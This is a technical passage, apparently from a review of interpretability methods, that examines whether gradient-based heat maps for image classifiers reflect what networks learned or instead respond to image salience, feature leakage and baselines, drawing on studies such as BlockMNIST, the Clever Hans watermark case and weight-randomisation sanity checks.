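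Nobody knows the true surface for photographs, so they built data with a known surface. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures to a few numbers and rebuilds them, on handwritten digits, then used it to generate new 32 by 32 digits from ten numbers each. The last column below gives the squares of their averages, which are roughly the share of each attribution's squared length that lies in the tangent space.

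| Attribution | Fraction in tangent space | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient times input, ordinary training | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed picture. Even after this training, about half of the gradient's squared length came from directions in which the data do not vary.

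Bordt and colleagues also enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels by 64 without adding new ways for the digits to vary. The fraction in tangent space fell for all the attribution methods they compared.

People prefer the look of attributions near the tangent space. On CIFAR-10, participants judged which of two maps highlighted the object better, and chose gradient times input 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times. On digits, they compared the tangent part of an attribution with the remainder. They called the tangent part more structured in 580 of 600 trials and the remainder in none. But these experiments measure only how a map looks. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even a random vector from the tangent space would look structured, so they treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

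An accurate classifier's gradients don't necessarily align with the tangent space. A classifier with no test errors can provably have a gradient that lies inside the tangent space for more than 49% of examples and is perpendicular to it for more than another 49%.

In the two-input model, the stray slope is left over from the random starting weights, but this doesn't seem to be the main cause in real networks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared gradients before and after training on four image data sets. The gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the initial ones and uncorrelated with them. In the digit experiment, alignment started at the random level, rose quickly early in training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Training itself therefore creates much of the stray slope,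 probably because the same weights affect many directions at once.

### Scores that shift together

The gradient of a class score can also mark an input that has no effect on the network's probabilities for any image, natural or not. The softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same function to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if two classes have scores $x_1$ and $-x_1$, adding $100x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the first score from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 100)$, although $x_2$ still has no effect on the probabilities.

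*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes from this that the gradient of a single score is meaningless on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image classifier. Altering the network in this way did not change its probabilities or the Grad-CAM maps computed from them, but the maps computed from its scores were strongly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner.

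Taking the gradient of the log probability removes this ambiguity, because the added function cancels:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla S_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j$$

Training doesn't fix a network's slope in directions without data. Even where there is data, a tiny ripple in the function can change its slope a lot. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

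The gradients of ordinary networks have so much freedom that it is surprising they show any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores partly act as a model of what pictures in each class look like. If we treat $\exp(S_i(x))$ as proportional to the probability density of picture $x$ within class $i$, the gradient of the score shows how to make the picture more typical of the class.

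They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, by training networks with penalties that moved this implicit density closer to the real one or further away. They then started from random inputs, followed each network's gradient to produce pictures of a given class, and had an independent network classify those pictures.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated pictures classified as intended |
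|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density moved closer | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density moved away | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Networks with similar accuracy can therefore have very different gradients. The simple penalty on gradient size did best, although it does not involve densities.

### Evidence from other pictures

Shah and colleagues identified another source of irrelevant marks, which they call feature leakage. The gradient for one image highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. They demonstrated this with BlockMNIST, a data set in which each image consists of two 28 by 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same kind of square pattern in both classes, so it carries no information about the class. Either block can be on top,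 chosen at random for each image.

Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of new pictures correctly. Setting the empty block to zero left nearly every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained ones highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues also ranked the pixels by gradient size and counted how many of the top ones fell in the empty block. A random ranking would put half of them there. The share of top pixels in the empty block was significantly larger for ordinary networks than for adversarially trained ones. This held for a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, at several cutoffs.

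If leakage is the cause, gradients should stop highlighting the irrelevant block when the digit never moves. In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on this version highlighted that block and left the lower one mostly blank. These networks could classify their training images without responding to digits in the lower block. When Shah and colleagues moved the digits there, accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

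This comparison is convincing because the empty pattern is equally uninformative in both versions, which differ only in whether a digit could have appeared in its place. Five other attribution methods also marked the empty block when the blocks swapped places: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), guided backpropagation and covering small squares. With the digit fixed at the top, all of them left the empty block unmarked except layer-wise relevance propagation, which still marked it on the ResNet-18.

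The gradient is accurate about the network here, which does use the pixels in the empty block, since drawing strokes of a digit there could change the score. But a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the square pattern was evidence for the answer. Shah and colleagues accept that the marks seem natural in hindsight, but point out that people use heat maps to learn which parts of a particular picture mattered, and the marks mislead them about that.

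Leakage also determines the network's response in some of the directions that the data leave unconstrained. No BlockMNIST picture has a digit in both blocks, so adding strokes to the empty block leads away from the data. When the digit is at the top, the data don't determine how the network should respond to strokes at the bottom, and it responds as it learned to from pictures with the digit at the bottom.

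### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of this task. The input has $d$ blocks of numbers, and the label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One block $j$, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal, a fixed vector $u$ of length 1 multiplied by the label. Every block also contains a little noise $\eta g_i$, where $g_i$ has length at most 1:

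$$x = (\eta g_1,\ \ldots,\ y u + \eta g_j,\ \ldots,\ \eta g_d), \qquad \eta < \frac{1}{10d}$$

The blocks in the first half correspond to the two positions in BlockMNIST where a digit can appear. Those in the second half never contain a signal.

The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU neurons, and gradient descent trains both layers. Chizat and Bach showed earlier that if such training converges, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. Such a classifier makes the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the data as large as possible for a given overall size of weights.

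The theorem shows that some maximum-margin classifier has a gradient that, for every input, has the same nonzero length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never contain the signal, but it doesn't show which of the remaining blocks contains it. The theorem doesn't rule out other maximum-margin classifiers with cleaner gradients, and real networks are finite and usually deeper than the one in the theorem.

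A case with ten single-number blocks and no noise shows why this happens. One of the first five inputs is −1 or +1 and the rest are 0. On these data, the classifier in the proof amounts to adding up the first five inputs:

$$A(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The sum is always right because only one term is nonzero, and its gradient is the same for all five inputs. A second classifier ignores any input whose size is below 0.5:

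$$B(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - 0.5,\ 0)$$

It is also always right, but it has a nonzero slope only where the signal is. For an example with $x_1 = 1$, the two compare as follows:

| Classifier | Score | Gradient for the first five inputs | Score after every input falls by 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.75 |
| B | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.15 |

Ordinary training leads to A because A has a much larger margin for the same size of weights. But many small changes to the input add up in A and reverse its answer, while B ignores most of them. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 should therefore lead to something like B.

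Experiments by Shah and colleagues agree with this. Ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden neurons gave equal weight to all five inputs, while adversarially trained ones clearly highlighted the one with the signal. There is still no proof for adversarial training. Shah and colleagues conjecture an exact form for the resulting classifier when the allowed changes are close to 0.5, but its printed weights put the cutoff at one third, so changing every input by 0.45 would defeat it. A cutoff of 0.5 avoids this problem and gives the same clean gradient.

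### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

In photographs, nobody can point to the empty block, so Shah and colleagues extended remove-and-retrain with a measure they call DiffROAR. They rank each picture's pixels by the size of the gradient, then make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top $k$ percent and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent. They train a new network on each copy and subtract:

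$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

| Data set | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | About 10 to 30 points below adversarial training at k = 10% | Positive |
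| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | No better than a random ranking at most values of k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |

Training against larger changes raised the scores further. With three other network designs, at $k$ = 20%, ordinary training gave about −5, 2 and 1 points, and adversarial training gave about 15. Because the negative scores depend on the design, it is safer to conclude that the gradients of ordinary networks rank pixels about as well as chance or worse.

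DiffROAR has the same main weakness as remove-and-retrain, since it assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features. They also tried the measure without retraining, but the results were inconsistent across types of network.

As in the retraining experiment by Carter and colleagues, the positions of the kept pixels may also carry information, which would favour any method whose map outlines the object. At $k$ = 50%, each set contains the pixels the other leaves out, so their positions carry the same information and the advantage disappears. The adversarially trained networks still scored above zero at this value, so positions can't explain the whole result.

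### Why adversarial training gives cleaner gradients

A small change $u$ to a picture $x$ alters the score by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. The most harmful change of length $\epsilon$ lowers the score by about $\epsilon \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$, so a network trained against such changes does better with a short gradient. For example, if the score is $x_1 + 100x_2$, changing $x_2$ by 0.01 changes the score by 1. Removing the second term would prevent this without hurting performance on the data.

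Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this to explain why the gradient shrinks unevenly. Its squared length splits into a part inside the tangent space and a part outside:

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \lVert\nabla_{\text{on}} f\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2$$

The network needs some slope inside the tangent space to tell the classes apart, so reducing that slope eventually lowers accuracy. The slope outside the tangent space can be reduced without this loss.

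Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that penalise sensitivity, and gradually increased the penalty. At first, the networks became less sensitive to noise outside the tangent space, while their sensitivity inside it stayed about the same. With stronger penalties, both kinds of sensitivity fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at intermediate strengths, judged by their similarity to the output of an image generator. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that training must follow this pattern.

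A gradient inside the tangent space can still mark the background, because backgrounds also vary in natural pictures. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split each picture into a signal and a remainder that is independent of the class, and argue that the best possible classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal. In one experiment, they added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as an irrelevant object. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

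They do not account for suppressors. They state that an input uncorrelated with the label gets zero weight in the best linear model, but in the fur and wall example, the wall's brightness is uncorrelated with the coat and has a weight of −1. The claim needs a further assumption, for example that the remainder is also unrelated to the noise in the signal.

Penalising sensitivity doesn't remove the suppressor either. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights, the ratio of the wall's weight to the fur's becomes $-4/(4+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 4$, the wall's weight is still half as large as the fur's in magnitude. A clean gradient can therefore still mark uninformative pixels.

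### Which network the cleaner map explains

The gradient of an adversarially trained network describes that network, not an ordinarily trained one. On BlockMNIST, the two networks gave the same answers on nearly all the test pictures, but they differed in how they would respond to faint strokes in the empty block. A gradient map that leaves the empty block blank is therefore accurate for the adversarially trained network but would be inaccurate for the ordinary one. On the four image data sets, adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the networks' answers differed too.

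An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret complicates this. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-100 pictures using the gradients of each of their four networks, replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the picture's average value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the altered pictures. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when the ranking came from the network with the gradient penalty, or the one with the improved density, than when it came from the ordinary network's own gradients.

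So a borrowed map can be a better guide to which pixels the ordinary network doesn't need. This is plausible if both networks rely on roughly the same objects and the ordinary network's own gradient mostly reflects slopes in directions that replacing pixels doesn't test. But the test only shows which pixels the network doesn't need to classify the image correctly. If the ordinary network had learned a shortcut that the other had not, the borrowed map could leave those pixels blank, and an engineer looking for the shortcut would miss it. The borrowed map would also hide the ordinary network's sensitivity to small, deliberate changes, which its own noisy gradient shows correctly.

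Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of class scores to interpret networks. Where this is unavoidable, they advise using the gradients only with networks trained under such penalties. Anyone who does so should also use the penalised network to make the decisions, since that is the network the map describes.

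## Why conspicuous image structure attracts attribution

Salience is how strongly a structure stands out in a picture because of its brightness, contrast or edges. It depends only on the picture, so training a network doesn't change it. A white watermark on a dark photograph is salient whether or not it is related to the class. If salience raises attribution, a heat map may mark the watermark for a reason unrelated to what the network learned.

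### How brightness and edges enter the scores

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In a linear model, where the gradient is the weight, a pixel with weight 0.1 scores 0.09 if its brightness is 0.9 and 0.01 if its brightness is 0.1.

The brighter pixel scores higher only because image files store bright colours as large numbers. Suppose we reverse the encoding and store each brightness $x$ as $x' = 1 - x$, so that white is 0. The model can adapt by changing the sign of its weight and adding a constant:

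$$0.1x = 0.1 - 0.1x'$$

The model's predictions stay the same for every picture, but the bright pixel now has a stored value of 0.1 and a weight of −0.1, so its score is −0.01. Switching from a black baseline to a white one gives the same score, since 0.1 × (0.9 − 1) is also −0.01.

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) describes a related test that adds the same image $m$ to every input and adjusts the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients, but in the linear case gradient times input changes from $w_i x_i$ to $w_i(x_i + m_i)$. If $m$ contains a shape, that shape can show up in the heat map without affecting any output. Integrated gradients have the same problem if the baseline stays black, but not if $m$ is also added to the baseline.

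Edges can affect even the plain gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) analyses a small network that slides one filter across an image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, they are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout, but it changes at an edge.

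A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Let the network add up $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - x_{i+1})$ along a row of six pixels, of which the first three have brightness 0.2 and the last three 0.9. Leaving out the two ends, we get:

| Pixel | Brightness | Input to its ReLU | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 everywhere except at the edge, even though this filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they prove the effect only for this filter.

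### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known success of heat maps involves a conspicuous mark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small patches and passes them to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

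For one photograph of a horse and rider, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced a heat map for the network that marked the horse and rider, while its map for the Fisher vector classifier mainly marked a copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark. It presents the case as evidence that explanations can expose models that give right answers for wrong reasons.

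Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits establish that the classifier used the tag, whether or not the heat map is reliable.

The heat map may have marked the tag because the classifier used it, or only because the tag was conspicuous. By comparison, removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's answer or its heat map, so in that case LRP did not mark a conspicuous object that the network ignored. But this comparison uses a single photograph, and the two classifiers needed different versions of LRP.

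### Cats, dogs and a watermark in three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, set out to test whether heat maps mark a watermark because it is informative. Stefan Haufe, who proposed the statistical association property, is again a co-author. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the data:

- In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have a pale, translucent watermark near the top.
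- In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal have it.
- In the third version, no picture has it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random starts for each of five data splits. The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher dog score to a random dog than to a random cat. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
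|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks learned the watermark as a shortcut. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then took each test picture with and without the watermark and measured the importance of the watermarked area. Their measure divides the average importance of a pixel in that area by the average for the whole picture, so 1 means nothing special. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means that the area gets about 24% of all the importance. They considered several explanations:

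| Explanation | Expected importance of the watermarked area |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Highest for the confounded networks, even when the watermark is absent, since its absence suggests a cat |
| Suppression | Higher for the balanced networks than for those that never saw a watermark |
| Novelty | High only when networks that never saw a watermark meet one |
| Salience | High whenever the watermark is present, whatever the training |
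| None of these, or a mixture | Any other pattern |

The researchers tested five attribution methods. They ran integrated gradients with a black baseline. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the picture. LRP-ε is the basic LRP rule with a small constant that keeps the division stable, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards through the network and discards negative values at each ReLU. For comparison, the researchers also used the output of a Laplace edge filter and the picture itself as heat maps.

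The next table gives the importance of the area when the watermark is present, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The picture itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

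Clark and colleagues summarise the values for the five attribution methods as about 2. Without the watermark, all the values were between 1.0 and 1.2. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

To compare the influences, they calculated how much of the variation in importance each one explained:

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Training, all three versions | Training, confounded or balanced |
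|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 15% | 3% |

The researchers conclude that salience drives attribution far more than anything the networks learned, though they say informativeness and novelty may also contribute. They want other researchers to re-examine earlier successes with heat maps. Brain lesions and cancer cells, for example, often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a map could mark them because they are conspicuous rather than because the network learned to use them.

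### Reversed colours and changed lightness

The watermark is both bright and full of sharp edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that white was 0 and black was 1. The new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. Reversing the encoding changes the sign of the Laplace filter's scores but not their size.

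LRP-ε and gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did too, except for networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible difference. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance.

Clark and colleagues treat both high stored values and strong local contrast as forms of salience. But visual salience can't explain why three methods changed direction after the reversal, because the watermark stands out just as much to a viewer as before. The methods' dependence on the baseline can explain the change. Integrated gradients and gradient SHAP multiply gradients by the input's distance from a baseline of zero, which is black in one encoding and white in the other, and LRP-ε behaves much like gradient times input. The results for deconvolution and LRP-αβ are a better fit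 for the idea that edges attract attribution.

The baseline also explains why the area scored so low without the watermark. In the confounded networks, a missing watermark is evidence for a cat, but a method that multiplies by brightness gives dark areas low scores even when the darkness is the evidence.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the third version, every picture had the same distribution of lightness.

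The confounded networks again learned the shortcut, with an AUROC of 0.97 on confounded pictures and only 0.64 on balanced ones. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. We would expect this from multiplying by the stored value, since lightening a picture raises that value.

Deconvolution was an exception to the study's general conclusion. With balanced training or unaltered lightness, changing the lightness of a picture made no noticeable difference to deconvolution's scores. With confounded training, deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures. Clark and colleagues describe this as the desired behaviour, because unusual lightness was useful evidence only in confounded training.

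### How far the watermark result supports the conclusion

The percentages understate the effect of training because they include all the pictures, half of which had no watermark for the networks to treat differently. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that, for the watermarked pictures alone, training explains about 40% to 65% of the variation, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 9% to 19%, which is still small.

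The watermark's importance differed most between networks that had seen watermarks and networks that had not, and it was highest in those that had not. These networks had learned nothing about watermarks, including how to ignore them. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark changed their scores. A heat map that marks the watermark is therefore correct about what these networks use, even though the watermark is uninformative.

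Clark and colleagues also made every importance score positive and averaged the three colour channels, which hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the network's output. Suppose two watermark pixels contribute +0.2 each to the dog score in a confounded network, but +0.2 and −0.2 in a balanced one. Without signs, the total importance is 0.4 in both networks, but with signs it is 0.4 in the confounded network and 0 in the balanced one. Signed scores might have made the two networks easier to tell apart.

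Every test picture existed with and without the watermark, so the researchers could have measured more directly how much the watermark changed each network's score and checked whether the attribution followed that change. The AUROC figures show this effect only roughly, because they describe whole test sets. The researchers could also have used the clean copy of each picture as the baseline for integrated gradients. All the attribution would then have fallen on the changed pixels, and its signed total would have equalled the watermark's effect on the score.

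The experiment also covers only a narrow range of cases. The networks had three convolutional layers, the methods ran mostly on default settings, and the study did not include a Fisher vector classifier, the type of model that relied on the original horse watermark. Because the watermark is translucent, the measured area also contains parts of the animals and their surroundings, which may be informative.

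Even so, absolute heat maps looked much the same whether a network had learned the shortcut from confounded training or had been trained on balanced data, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses such maps to look for shortcuts. A viewer who saw the watermark highlighted would have had to edit it out of the image, as Lapuschkin's team did, to find out whether the network had learned the shortcut.

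### What happens when the weights are random

Another way to test how much a heat map depends on the picture is to remove what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working down one layer at a time until all the weights were random. If a heat map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

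When layers were given random weights, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly did. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

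Gradient times input shows the outline of a handwritten digit because black pixels have value zero. The product is therefore zero there whatever the weights, and only the digit's pixels can be nonzero. If you multiply the image by random weights and take absolute values, the result still looks like a digit.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks can't have learned how digits relate to their labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and absolute-value maps from integrated gradients still showed its shape. The researchers warn that a viewer could mistake these maps for real explanations. Their edge detector produced similar pictures without any network, as the edge filters did in the tetromino tests.

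Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map of a trained network should mark the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, in which case the two networks' maps should look alike.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from that of a random network. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A ResNet-18 learned this task with about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while the map from a random network marked both. They conclude that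 guided backpropagation passes the test on these tasks, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

The evidence consists of example pictures and is more favourable than the BlockMNIST results, where guided backpropagation marked the empty block. But an espresso and a baboon are both conspicuous, so salience alone can't explain why only one of them was highlighted.

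*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. Most of these researchers had helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the test. They first show that the test favors noise. Adebayo's team compared maps partly with the structural similarity index, which depends on how matching patches of two maps vary together. A map of random numbers doesn't vary with any other map, so it gets one of the best possible scores while explaining nothing. The gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, which may be why they pass so easily.

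Their other objection is that a partly random network still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the network respond to it. Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a randomly weighted neuron, and every neuron in one group is at least five times as active as any in the other. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the theorem in the paper implies a chance of at most about 6% that the less active group contributes more. But if the less active group has 100 times as many neurons, the limit rises to about 35%.

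In an experiment on VGG-16, Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers and randomised the rest. LRP still marked faces and the outline of a fish, and still left out the lake and the grass. In ResNets, skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When the researchers randomised a layer in one of these networks, the class scores remained correlated with the original ones, so an accurate heat map should have remained similar too.

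This argument works less well at the end of the test, when every layer is random and no learned response remains. The strongest "activity" is then in the bright pixels of the picture itself. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared maps from before and after complete randomisation, using absolute scores. On VGG-16, the rank correlation for LRP-ε was 0.34, the highest of the methods tested. On a ResNet-50 it was 0.25, close to the result for integrated gradients. Part of the ranking therefore comes from the picture and the network's design, but most of it is lost when the network is randomised.

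Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradient methods when they blurred the patches each method rated most important and measured the fall in the network's score. An edge detector might do well on this test too, since blurring changes a patch most where it has sharp detail. Binder and colleagues accept that a heat map should respond to changes in the weights. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether it does, not to rank methods by how much their maps change, since that would favour methods with noisy maps. Sarpong and Commey similarly call randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

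Researchers have run the same kind of test on vision transformers. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that maps from the Grad-ECLIP method change visibly as a standard transformer's weights are randomized. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) report large changes in the maps from their own methods. These maps therefore do not depend only on the picture. The tests do not show whether a conspicuous but uninformative mark attracts attribution in a transformer, because none of them varied how informative such a mark was.

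*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) picks ten layers at random, randomises them, and treats a larger change in the map as evidence that the map depends more on what the network learned. But a noisier map would also change more, so the objection about noise applies here too.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduces DiFull, a test that compares an attribution map with a known fact about the network, whereas randomisation tests compare one map with another. The researchers arrange several photographs in a grid and alter the classifier so that each class score depends on only one cell. Any attribution for that score outside its cell is wrong, even if it falls on a conspicuous object.

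An edge detector fails this test because it marks edges in every cell. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients always pass, because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the input has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM can fail because it averages the gradient over the whole grid to get one weight for each feature, then applies that weight everywhere. It can therefore highlight the same feature in a cell that has no connection to the score.

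Integrated gradients are therefore not just edge detectors, even though their maps of absolute values can look similar. But passing DiFull does not protect against the watermark problem. The watermark lies in an area that can affect the network's output, so the gradient there is usually not zero, and a bright mark differs so much from a black baseline that even a small gradient can produce a high score.

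## Backgrounds that predict the class

The watermark on the horse photographs and the water around a ship both help predict the class, though neither is part of the object. A network that relies on water will usually still recognise ships in a new harbour, but one that relies on the watermark fails on photographs from another source. Whether a network should use a background therefore depends on where people will use the network.

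### Stable context and shortcuts

Water is stable context for ships because ships float on water everywhere. A hospital's marker on an X-ray is a shortcut if it predicts a disease only because that hospital treats more patients with the disease.

A single collection of images can't show whether the link between a background feature and a class will last. Suppose half the pictures in one collection show ships, and water surrounds 90% of the ships and 10% of the other vehicles. In a second collection, half the X-rays show a disease, and a marker appears on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. These percentages are the same in both collections, so no calculation on them can show that only one of the links will last.

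A picture classifier might use three cues to distinguish two equally common classes. Two cues come from the object, and each indicates the right class 80% of the time. The third comes from the context and is right 90% of the time in training, but may be less reliable when the setting changes. If the cues err independently, the most accurate classifier in training follows the object cues when they agree and the context when they don't. A classifier that ignores the context has to guess when the object cues disagree, which happens in 32% of pictures.

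| Setting | Context cue is right | Accuracy using context | Accuracy ignoring context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, or anywhere the link holds | 90% | 92.8% | 80% |
| The link has vanished | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| The link has reversed | 10% | 67.2% | 80% |

A classifier that ignores the context is 12.8 points less accurate than one that uses it where the link between context and class holds, and 12.8 points more accurate where the link has reversed. Where the link has vanished, both are equally accurate, but the classifier that uses context is overconfident. When the object cues disagree in that setting, it assigns its answer a probability of 90% but is right half the time.

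A perfect heat map would mark the context in all three settings, because the model is the same in each. Data from a second setting can expose a shortcut if the link between the context and the class changes there. But such data can't prove that the link is stable, since the same coincidence may hold in both settings, so judging stability also requires knowing why the context and the class occur together.

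### Swapping backgrounds

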